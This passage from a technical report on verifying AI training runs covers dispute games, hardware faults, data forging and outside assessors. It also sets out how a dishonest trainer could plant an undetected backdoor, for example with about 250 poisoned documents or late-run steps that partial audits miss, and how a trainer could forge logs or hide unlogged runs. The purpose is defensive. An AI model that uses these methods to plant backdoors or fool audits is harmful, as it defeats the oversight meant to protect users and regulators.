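3. They compare roots. If the roots match, so do all the checkpoints, and there is no dispute.
4. If the roots differ, they compare the hashes one level down, starting with the left half. If the left halves differ, they continue there. If the left halves match, they continue in the right half.
5. They repeat this until they reach a single checkpoint. They disagree about this one but agree about the one before it.
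6. The judge loads the last agreed checkpoint, replays the segment that follows, and compares the result with both sides' hashes.

Suppose there are 1,024 checkpoints, numbered 0 to 1,023, and the two sides first disagree at number 700. Each round halves the range, so the search takes ten rounds:

| Round | Range in dispute | Left half | Do the left halves match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,023 | 0–511 | Yes |
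| 2 | 512–1,023 | 512–767 | No |
| 3 | 512–767 | 512–639 | Yes |
| 4 | 640–767 | 640–703 | No |
| 5 | 640–703 | 640–671 | Yes |
| 6 | 672–703 | 672–687 | Yes |
| 7 | 688–703 | 688–695 | Yes |
| 8 | 696–703 | 696–699 | Yes |
| 9 | 700–703 | 700–701 | No |
| 10 | 700–701 | 700 | No |

The judge then replays only the segment from checkpoint 699 to checkpoint 700. Neither side can invent hashes during the search, because each pair must combine into the hash above it. If the two sides already disagree at checkpoint 0, the judge checks the starting weights against the specification instead.

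The search takes fewer rounds if the trainer reveals more hashes at a time. In the original game, a computation of $t$ steps takes $\log t / \log c$ rounds when one side publishes $c$ hashes per round. With 32 hashes per round, searching 1,024 checkpoints takes two rounds.

A verifier who has replayed only a sample of segments already knows which segment is in dispute, so the search can start inside that segment. If the log has a hash for every step, as Open-1B's does, the judge would have to replay only the first step that doesn't match.

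The game works only if honest parties always get bit-identical results, so the judge needs either matching hardware and software or a method for exact replay across different hardware. If the judge's result matches neither side's, both sides may be wrong, or the judge's setup may be faulty.

### From one step to one operation

Even one training step of a large model may be too much for the judge to re-run, so in *Verde*, Arun and colleagues continue the search inside the step. Their client gives the same job to two or more computing providers, and a judge, called the referee, settles any disagreement. The client can be the referee.

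Hashing a large model after every step is slow. One hash of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its optimizer values took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3, so hashing every step of an 8,000-step run would take 33 hours. Verde's providers instead save a few checkpoints and add finer ones only if there is a dispute. With 20 checkpoints, they first find the 400-step segment where they diverged. They rerun it with a checkpoint every 20 steps, then rerun the 20 steps where they diverged and hash each one. They repeat 420 steps in all, or about 5 percent of the run. With 100 checkpoints they would repeat only about 1 percent, but storage for the same model would rise from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes, counting only the weights.

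Once they know the step, the providers run it again and record every operation in it, such as a matrix multiplication or an optimizer update. Each record names the operation and includes hashes of its inputs and outputs. The judge checks that the records match the hash each provider gave for the whole step, then finds the first record on which the providers differ. There are three cases:

- **The operation or its connections differ.** The judge looks at the client's description of the model to see which provider is right.
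- **An input differs.** If the input comes from the starting checkpoint, only the honest provider can prove with a Merkle tree that its version belongs there. If it comes from an earlier operation, the judge looks up that operation's output, on which both providers agree.
- **Only the output differs.** The judge obtains the inputs and performs the operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes the judge about a hundredth of the computation and communication needed for the whole step. The judge can also split a large operation further. Teutsch and Reitwießner show how to reduce a dispute over a matrix product to one multiplication and one addition. Suppose one entry of the product is 2×5 + 3×1 + 4×2, and the solver (the party defending its result) claims that it equals 22. The challenger publishes the running totals 0, 10, 13 and 21. The solver must point to a wrong total, and the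 judge checks only the multiplication and addition that produced it. Since all the totals are right, the solver loses. With floating-point numbers, both sides would also have to add the products in the same order.

### What Verde assumes and costs

If at least one provider is honest, the judge accepts the correct result and can prove wrong any provider that returned a different result. If none is honest, the judge will accept a false result, and there will be no dispute if they all return the same one. Arun and colleagues warn that providers who share a data centre may suffer related faults. Srivastava and colleagues similarly assume that at least one verifier is honest.

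Teutsch and Reitwießner think it's unrealistic to expect people on an open network to check others' work for free, so their system would insert deliberate errors into about one task in a thousand and pay a large prize for finding them. They estimated that checking fees would be 5 to 50 times the cost of the task. A client or regulator has its own reasons to check, so an audit probably doesn't need such prizes.

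Verde at least doubles the computation, because two providers do the whole job. Both also have to use the slower RepOps, so for a one-billion-parameter model on A100 GPUs they would together use about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run, before any dispute. The published measurements cover hashing and RepOps but not a complete dispute. Gensyn has since used Verde in Judge, its system for verifying evaluations in a prediction market, according to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*. Verifying those evaluations is a much smaller job than settling a dispute over a large training run.

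### Silent hardware errors

The game shows whose result is wrong but not why, and a faulty chip can make an honest trainer's result wrong. The chip may give a wrong answer without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory doesn't prevent this, because the fault is often in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, measured how often this happens in training runs at ByteDance. Their detector found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Most incidents did not trigger the training software's own alarms.

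Other companies' figures are of the same order of magnitude. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs, so it had about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Meta's count excludes errors that did not stop the run.

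At ByteDance's rate, a run as small as Open-1B has less than a 2 percent chance of an incident, but a 54-day run on 16,000 GPUs would have about ten. If each incident corrupted one segment in a log of 1,000, a verifier who replayed 30 random segments would find at least one corrupted segment 26 percent of the time, and a verifier who replayed everything would always find some. Rejecting a log after a single mismatch would therefore fail many honest trainers on the largest runs. The problem could be worse without a way to detect faulty GPUs, because a faulty GPU could keep corrupting steps for weeks.

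Trainers can find many of these errors during the run with the help of exact replay. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a second ByteDance system, which splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same batch, and compares hashes of their results. It then replays the faulty step on a healthy group of machines to find the first operation that differs, much as Verde does. They report that deterministic training changed the time per step by no more than 0.01 percent, far less than the slowdowns that Xia and colleagues measured. The slowdown may therefore be a weak excuse for a large developer that can't replay its own run.

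After finding an error, the trainer should return to the last good checkpoint and repeat the steps, so that the final log contains no bad segment.

### Software changes and lost data

Software can also cause an honest mismatch. If someone updated a library during the run without recording it, every segment after the update may fail, and the verifier can test for this by replaying a few of those segments with the updated library. Bugs that depend on timing are harder to identify, because the original software may not give the same result twice. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, describes hash checks that the developers used mainly to catch defective GPUs. The checks also exposed communication bugs, copies of the model that had drifted apart, and data races, in which the result depends on which process finishes first.

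A trainer may also have lost a file. If replay is exact, the trainer can rebuild a lost checkpoint from an earlier one and check the result against the committed hash. Lost training data is more serious, since the trainer can replace it only if another copy exists.

### Telling a fault from tampering

The verifier should first repeat the replay on several machines. The results narrow down the cause:

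| Cause | Verifier's repeated replays | Segments that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the verifier's machine | Match the log on other machines | None, once repeated |
| Unrecorded software change | Agree with each other but not with the log | Usually all those after the change |
| Fault in the trainer's GPU | Agree with each other but not with the log | One, or several that used the same GPU |
| Tampering | Agree with each other but not with the log | Any number, including one |

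A single hardware error and a single altered step look the same in this test, because either one makes only its own segment fail.

The trainer could blame the mismatch on a particular GPU, and the verifier could test it. Lei and colleagues found that all the faults they detected came from permanently damaged GPUs, so the same GPU may fail again, though it may take a very long time. When they ran a small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues found some GPUs that made an error in every replay of the step that had exposed the defect, and others that did so in only one replay in 100 million. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of their defective GPUs, so a GPU that passes a test may still have caused the mismatch. Finding a defect doesn't clear the trainer either, since a dishonest trainer could keep a defective GPU to blame for mismatches.

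If the trainer's detector saved the wrong output, that output would be better evidence. The verifier could insert it into the replay and see whether the remaining steps lead to the logged checkpoint. If they do, the verifier knows exactly where the run departed from the declared procedure and can judge whether a chip could have caused it. To do so, the verifier can compare the output with the error patterns in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which used three million hours of simulation to find out which bits flip together in a faulty GPU and how the wrong values are arranged. This comparison is rarely possible without the saved output, because by the end of the step a single wrong number may have slightly changed nearly every weight.

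The number of faults a trainer claims also helps the verifier judge whether the claims are plausible. The probability of two faults on different GPUs would be well below one in a thousand in a run the size of Open-1B, but two such faults would be ordinary in a run on 16,000 GPUs. The largest developers would therefore find it easiest to pass off tampering as a fault. A fault report written before the challenge is stronger evidence than one written afterwards, but it isn't proof, because a dishonest trainer knows which steps it altered and could file a false report for them in advance.

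If the cause remains unclear, the verifier should treat the segment as failed without claiming to know why. A client can require the contractor to repeat the run from the last good checkpoint. A regulator may find repeating a large run impractical, but shouldn't excuse the mismatch just because hardware errors are common. Altering one segment may be enough to plant a backdoor.

### When the trainer refuses to answer

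The game also needs a rule for missed responses, because a trainer who is about to lose could stop replying. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's version, whichever side misses a deadline loses immediately. Srivastava and colleagues likewise count the audit as failed if the trainer doesn't reveal a requested hash in time, and Xia and colleagues treat missing records in much the same way.

Deadlines have to leave enough time to repeat the disputed parts of the run. In Verde, a provider with 20 checkpoints from a 28-day run would need about a day and a half. The verifier needs deadlines too, or it could make an accusation and leave it unresolved.

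A trainer has little excuse for withholding hashes, since they reveal practically nothing about the model. It may have good reasons to withhold a checkpoint or training data, such as trade secrets or privacy law. Before training starts, the two sides should therefore agree on who may see this material and where. If the trainer then refuses access on the agreed terms, the verifier should count the segment as failed.

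A refusal still doesn't show what the trainer was hiding, or that it was hiding anything. The verifier can report that the trainer failed the audit, but not that it used forbidden data or planted a backdoor. If the trainer is a government or a company that nobody can compel, the refusal may end the audit and leave the trainer's claims unverified.

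## What a passed replay leaves unproved

If the trainer hands over everything the verifier asks for and every segment replays bit for bit, the verifier knows that the declared data, code and settings lead from the first checkpoint to the last. But the declared data may itself be harmful, and the trainer may have left things out of the log.

### Poison in the declared data

Replay repeats the arithmetic of training, so a run on poisoned data can pass just as easily as a run on clean data. Poisoning means planting examples in the training data to change how a model behaves, often by giving it a backdoor. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that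 the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

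Fine-tuning gave similar results with a more dangerous backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the rest of the data held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that normally follows.

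Donaghy and colleagues write that their audit of Open-1B can detect backdoors that rely on undisclosed data. A replay of all 80,957 steps would certainly expose undisclosed data, though the verifiers would still have to work out that a backdoor caused the mismatch. A partial audit gives much less assurance. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and, within 300 steps, trained it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. In Open-1B, 300 steps would fill three segments, and 28 randomly chosen replays would include at least one of them only 10 percent of the time. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, so a trainer would do best to plant one near the end of the run.

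A dishonest trainer could also declare the poisoned documents along with everything else, which is easier. Open-1B's training data comes from four public collections with 332 million documents in total. Donaghy and colleagues relied on the collections' own quality filters and added only three: a minimum educational score for one collection, limits on licence and file size for the code, and the removal of empty documents. Nothing suggests that anyone poisoned these collections, but if someone had planted 250 poisoned documents in them, every step would still replay perfectly. A verifier who read a million documents at random would have only a slightly better than even chance of seeing at least one of the 250.

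To rule out poisoning, the verifier has to search the data and test the finished model. A simple filter would probably find strings of random tokens, but other attacks are harder to spot. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for that response would not reveal the attack. The verifier should also read the training code, because a replay that runs the trainer's code will reproduce any backdoor the code inserts.

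Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases, but say that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That claim is too strong, since nobody can reliably predict what a model will learn from 400 billion tokens by looking at them. The audit is more useful once something has gone wrong. For example, if somebody discovers a trigger in the model, investigators can search the exact training data for it and find the steps that used the documents containing it.

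### Replacing a batch after training

A trainer may also want to hide data it used, such as personal records it is legally required to delete. It could keep every checkpoint and change only the log, replacing each batch that contains those records with a batch without them that produces nearly the same update. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced this technique, now known as data forging, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They were studying unlearning, which means removing an example's influence from a trained model, and showed that a developer could appear to have done it without changing any weights.

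A trainer can hide the use of a record more easily than a thief can forge a log, because the trainer already has a true log and has to change only the steps that used the record.

Forging is possible because an update is an average over the examples in a batch, and averages over large batches tend to be alike. Let $\bar u$ be the update from a batch of $b$ examples, $\mu$ the average update over all possible examples, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the update from a single example. Then

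$$\Pr\big(\lVert \bar u - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, at most 10 percent of batches of 1,000 examples are further than 0.1 from $\mu$, and at most 0.1 percent of batches of 100,000 examples are. Two batches within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so one can replace the other if the verifier's tolerance is at least $2\varepsilon$.

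To forge a step, Thudi and colleagues draw many random batches from the data without the unwanted record, compute the update from each, and keep the batch whose update is closest to the real one. They tested this on the small digit classifier LeNet-5. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged updates differed from the real ones by about $10^{-6}$ in $\ell_2$ distance. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when they took every replacement batch from a fixed set of 1,000 images, one sixtieth of the dataset. A trainer could then deny having used any of the other 59,000 images. Thudi and colleagues describe these results as initial and accept that a stricter check might catch the forgeries.

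*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applied the idea to privacy disputes. A membership inference test estimates from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. If the test indicates that it was, the developer can answer with a forged log in which the record never appears. Kong and colleagues reused forged batches for many records, which let them produce such logs with about a thousandth of the computation. They obtained valid logs for at least 98.8 percent of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for outliers, presumably because no batch of ordinary images has the same effect as one containing a very unusual image.

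Whether a forged log passes depends on the tolerance. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replayed honest training of four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, and compared the errors with those of forged batches:

| Number format and forgery | Largest honest error | Size of the forging error |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, whole batch replaced | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ | At least 10,000 times the honest error |
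| 32-bit, one example in 2,000 replaced | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| bfloat16, whole batch replaced | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | About 100 times |
| bfloat16, one example in 100 replaced | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | At its closest, from equal to 10 times |

A verifier with a well-chosen tolerance should easily catch a batch that the trainer has replaced entirely. A single replaced example is harder to catch, especially in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language model training. Forging worked best on examples that the model already predicted well, because these contribute little to the gradient.

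Choosing the tolerance is difficult if the verifier doesn't know the trainer's hardware. Honest replays of LeNet-5 on the same GPU differed by about $10^{-8}$. When Suliman and colleagues trained on one type of GPU and replayed on another, with deterministic settings on both, the difference was about $10^{-6}$. A verifier that set the tolerance from replays on its own machine would reject that honest log.

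With the same deterministic settings and the same type of GPU, the honest error was zero, so the verifier could reject any difference at all. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues have proved that existing forging methods cannot reach zero error, and they ask whether another method could. For a simple network, finding a second batch with exactly the same gradient means solving linear equations. There may be infinitely many solutions, but most are unusable because they contain impossible pixel values or fractional labels. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a usable solution is computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

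This is good evidence that exact replay defeats data forging, but that remains a conjecture. It also limits Thudi and colleagues' conclusion that no log can prove that particular data was left out of training, because they assumed that rounding errors would always force the verifier to accept some difference between the log and the replay.

Rounding is another reason to compare the optimizer's moments as well as the weights. In bfloat16, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so two slightly different gradients may produce the same new weight after rounding. Open-1B's hashes also cover its 32-bit moments, so different gradients are much less likely to produce the same hash.

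Even an exact replay can miss a false claim about where a document came from. If the same article appears in two collections, the trainer can use the copy from the one it had no permission to use and log the copy from the other. The replay will still match because the text is identical. Donaghy and colleagues did not remove the overlap between their two web collections, so Open-1B's data may contain such pairs. The verifier needs other records, such as dated downloads and licences, to establish a document's source.

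### Tying the data to the run

A trainer can't swap batches afterwards if it committed to them beforehand. In their method, proof-of-training-data, Choi and colleagues go further and make the randomness of the run depend on the data. The trainer hashes every example $d_1$ to $d_a$, joins the hashes together with a random number $r$, and hashes the result to get the seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r\big)$$

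Here $\|$ means joining end to end. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer chooses $r$, so it can train more than once on the same data.

Changing one comma in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer therefore can't design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular step. It would need to know the weights at that step, but changing the example to suit them would change the seed and so the whole run. This blocks the earlier forgeries that altered images to fit invented checkpoints.

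It also gives some support for uniqueness, the requirement that no other dataset could have led to the same model. Choi and colleagues argue that nobody could feasibly find a second dataset whose own seed leads to the same final weights. Their argument is informal and assumes, among other things, that runs with different starting weights end with final weights that are far apart.

Open-1B doesn't have this protection. Its seed was 42 and didn't depend on what the documents contained. A trainer using such a scheme could replace one document with another of the same length without changing the order of the rest. In principle, the trainer could run the training up to some step, look at the weights, and then write a document to suit them. Every step of the resulting run would replay exactly.

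The seed can't cover reinforcement learning data, because that data doesn't exist when the run starts. If the data arrives in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each batch.

The second part of proof-of-training-data is meant for segments that the verifier has no time to replay. It relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

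$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the average loss on held-out text is 3.0 and the loss on a training document is 2.9, memorization is 0.1. If the log is accurate, memorization should rise sharply at the first checkpoint after the segment containing the document and then fade.

Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. It also appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, and was clearer in the larger ones. In the smallest Pythia model, it became faint near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Testing 1 percent of the examples was usually enough. The verifier only has to run the model on those examples, which adds about 1.3 percent to the original run's computation, so it can test every segment.

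They then tried several kinds of false log on GPT-2:

- **Joining two runs.** They switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped, and the model's memory of the earlier segments disappeared at the same point.
- **Interpolating.** They filled part of the log with points on a straight line between two checkpoints. The spacing of the points can hide jumps in the weights and the loss, but the invented checkpoints had not memorized the data listed before them.
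- **Skipping data.** They left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data. The test distinguished even small omissions from honest training.
- **Adding data.** The memorization test missed the secretly added text and code that replay had exposed, but the weights moved unusually far.

The test for skipped data compares the segment's data with held-out text. The verifier measures how much the model's memorization of each held-out example rose over the segment and sets a threshold that the lowest tenth fall below. Few examples that the model trained on fall below it. If the trainer skipped half of the segment's data, the skipped examples behave like held-out text, so a tenth of them, or 5 percent of the segment, fall below the threshold. Dividing 5 percent by 10 percent gives an estimate of one half for the share skipped. The true share may be lower because some examples the model trained on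 also fall below the threshold, so a high estimate is a reason to replay the segment but doesn't prove cheating.

The test can't find added data because the verifier doesn't know which examples to look for. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape both this test and the check on how far the weights move. Each of their segments contained about 490 million tokens, so even the smaller addition, 5 percent of code, came to about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents in the poisoning experiments had 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer. The method is therefore unlikely to reveal a backdoor planted with undisclosed data, and Choi and colleagues list backdoors among the attacks it misses.

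*OVIG* also tested its second-gradient attack on Qwen3-4B against a check based on memorization. The attack changed 86 percent of the chosen answers, the same share as with no check. The trainer still uses all the declared examples, so the model memorizes them as usual. The comparison covers only the memorization signal, on segments of 10 steps, while the full method of Choi and colleagues also measures weight changes and replays some segments.

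The memorization test adds nothing for a segment that the verifier has already replayed exactly. The seed still restricts how the trainer could have chosen the data.

### Runs that are not in the log

A log describes one run, and the trainer may have carried out others. This matters most when an agreement limits how much computation a developer may use or what kinds of model it may train, because the developer could produce a perfect log for a permitted model while training a forbidden one elsewhere.

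Unlogged runs can also affect the model that the verifier is checking, even when the replay matches. For example, a developer might train ten models that differ only in their random numbers and submit the one that does best on a safety test, which makes the training method look more reliable than it is. The developer might also use an undisclosed model to write training data for the declared one.

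Registering every run in advance, as Liu and Sharma require, would prevent selective reporting if the trainer also had to report how each run ended. If a model wrote any of the training data, the log should name that model and include the prompts and settings, so the verifier can ask for that model's own training log.

Registration doesn't reveal a run that the trainer keeps secret. To detect one, the verifier needs a detailed account of what the trainer's chips were doing, including during interruptions. Interruptions to the Open-1B run added up to 1.7 days, in which the same cluster could have trained a model of that size on about 167 billion tokens at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary PyTorch. An account of known machines can't rule out others, so the verifier would also need evidence such as purchase records, electricity use or inspections.

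### From the last checkpoint to the model in use

Training logs may also end before the model is finished. The Open-1B audit covers only pretraining, and developers usually fine-tune a model before they release it. Souly and colleagues showed that a few poisoned examples during fine-tuning can plant a backdoor. A developer could also edit the weights directly.

The basic safeguard is still to check that the released weights are the ones in the log's last checkpoint. The verifier should compare the weights themselves rather than file hashes, since saving the same weights in a different format changes the hash.

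A developer that fine-tunes the model needs a second log that starts from the exact final state of the first. If the developer merges several models or rounds the weights to fewer bits, it should publish the code and settings so that the verifier can repeat the conversion and compare the results. After any unlogged change, however small, the verifier can no longer trace the released model back to the training log.

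People who download a model can check its weights themselves, but those who use it over the internet see only its answers, so the company could serve them a different model or switch between models. A verifier can test for this by recomputing the answers to a random sample of past requests with the logged weights. The company would have to record each prompt, the settings and the random numbers, and generate text in a way that the verifier can reproduce exactly. It should also commit to these records before the verifier draws the sample.

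The sample of requests should come from ordinary traffic, because a company that recognised test requests could use the logged model only for those. If the company used another model for 1 percent of requests, 300 random checks would detect it about 95 percent of the time. They would rarely detect another model used for only a handful of users. The records also need to include any hidden instructions and filters the company adds, since these can change the answers without changing the weights.

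Secure hardware could instead report which weights a server has loaded, which would cover every request. The verifier would then have to trust the hardware, and *OVIG* cites recent attacks that extracted information from AI systems protected in this way.

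## Letting outsiders check without handing over the model and data

A verifier who replays training needs the weights, the data and the code, and most developers won't publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Publishing hashes instead doesn't solve this, because a verifier can't resume training from a hash.

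A developer has four options. It can publish everything anyway, let a trusted auditor work on its premises, have secure hardware do the checking, or prove mathematically that it trained the model as declared.

### Publishing everything

Gensyn took the most open approach with Open-1B, releasing the weights, the pretraining data, a checkpoint for every hundredth step, the code and the audit software. Donaghy and colleagues contrast this with open-source models such as OLMo, whose data and recipe are public but whose training outsiders can't reproduce exactly. Outsiders can check Open-1B themselves instead of trusting an appointed auditor, and anyone who finds a mismatch can show it to everyone else.

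At the 15 hours per step estimated earlier, one laptop would take about 140 years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to certify individual steps, much as users of open-source software may each check one module. A thousand laptops could in theory cover all 80,957 steps in about 50 days if no two volunteers checked the same step.

The release shows how much of the run outsiders could check. Donaghy and colleagues give no figure for how much volunteers have certified, and there seems to be no public count.

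Even a count of completed checks would be hard to interpret, because volunteers who choose their own steps will sometimes choose the same ones. If they pick at random among $N$ steps, the share of the run covered after $n$ checks is on average

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^n \approx 1 - e^{-n/N}$$

For Open-1B, this gives:

| Checks completed | Share of steps covered | Steps still unchecked |
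|---|---|---|
| 80,957 (one per step on average) | 63% | About 29,800 |
| Three times as many | 95% | About 4,000 |
| Five times as many | 99.3% | About 550 |
| Twelve times as many | Nearly 100% | Probably none or one |

Real volunteers won't pick steps at random. They may prefer the first and last steps, or places where the loss jumped. They also have a reason to prefer steps just after a checkpoint, which need the least replaying. A dishonest trainer could guess this and put a false step shortly before the next checkpoint.

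Assigning whole segments by a public random draw would be better. About 810 replays would then cover the run, but each would take two months on a laptop, so the organisers would need volunteers with faster machines.

The trainer could also pose as volunteers and certify its own false steps. If 30 percent of the volunteers worked for the trainer and the draw assigned three to each segment, a given false segment would have a 2.7 percent chance of getting only dishonest volunteers. Reports of a mismatch are easier to trust than certificates because anyone can repeat the segment, and one confirmed mismatch outweighs any number of certificates for it.

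### An auditor on the premises

A developer that wants to keep its model private could show the material to a few auditors and let them publish only the result. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applies this idea to governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs or check each other's compliance with an agreement. It has three parts:

1. Firmware on AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
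2. The developer keeps a training transcript for each run, with enough information to prove what training produced those weights.
3. Governments monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

An inspector retrieves snapshots from a sample of chips and asks the developer for the transcript that explains each one. The inspector then checks each transcript by re-running parts of it, using a variant of proof-of-learning. Shavit aims to keep the developer's models, data and settings confidential throughout.

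The snapshots connect the log to what the chips did. If the developer has no transcript that explains a snapshot, the inspector has reason to suspect an undeclared run. The inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of visiting every one. Suppose a country has a million tracked chips and somebody uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. A random sample of 300 chips would include at least one from that run 95 percent of the time. The inspector would learn something from that chip only if its firmware had saved a snapshot during the run and the owner had not tampered with it.

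Exact replay would allow each snapshot to be only a hash of the chip's weights, because the developer could account for the hash by reproducing those weights bit for bit. Otherwise the chip would have to store the weights themselves, which take up far more space and are harder to keep secret.

Shavit's scheme is still a proposal and would need chip manufacturers to cooperate. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that verification tools in general aren't ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

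### The embedded assessors of 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside assessors would work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

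OpenAI said in September that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. In November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessors have described their work:

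- **Apollo Research.** Six people will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms, and whether training encourages this.
- **Transluce.** In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for behaviour such as deception after the main phase of training.

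OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but concluded that it falls short of the promise.

It is unclear whether any of these assessors can read complete training logs or have a right to replay segments. METR's access at Anthropic might well extend to logs, and Apollo Research will study models throughout training. But reading a log does not show whether it is accurate, and no assessor appears to have reported replaying a segment.

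Readers of an outside assessment may have to take much of it on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

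The result of a replay would be easier to publish. An assessor could report the log's root hash, the random number used to select the segments, and the fact that all 28 matched. None of this reveals anything useful about how the model works, so the developer would have little reason to redact it.

Readers would still have to trust the assessor, and the assessor would have to control the machines used for the replay. The agreement should also let the assessor publish a mismatch. A domestic regulator could probably appoint an assessor it trusts, but a rival government is unlikely to rely on one chosen by the developer.

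### Secure hardware

If no person can be allowed to see the model, a processor might do the checking instead. Many modern processors can run a program in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. The chip isolates the program and its memory from everything else on the machine, including the owner's own software. It can also give an outsider signed evidence of which program it ran, which is called attestation:

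1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The chip hashes the program that the owner loads into the enclave.
3. The outsider sends a fresh random number, so that the owner can't answer with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the program's hash, the random number and the program's result.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected.

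Running all of the training in an enclave would be simplest but is far too slow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training job for a fairly small image model took 211 seconds inside an enclave and 7 seconds outside. Large language models don't fit in an enclave at all. The paper's system, AFTUNE, therefore trains on ordinary GPUs and uses an enclave on a CPU to recompute selected pieces afterwards.

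AFTUNE is for clients who pay a provider to fine-tune a model that the provider wants to keep secret. The client supplies the data and settings, and the provider publishes a hash of the base model. AFTUNE then divides the training into blocks, each covering some of the training steps and some of the model's layers, which are the stages that process the data in turn. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a block might cover four layers over eight training steps, so every eight steps produce eight blocks.

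For each block, the provider saves the weights and optimizer values at the start and end, and the numbers that cross the block's edges at every step. It sends the client hashes of all these. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so one block's output has to match the next block's input.

After training, the client picks blocks to check. The enclave loads each one, compares the saved values with the hashes, repeats the computation, and reports to the client whether the results agree within a tolerance. The enclave holds only a few layers at a time, and the client never sees the weights.

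Larger blocks slow training less but take longer to check:

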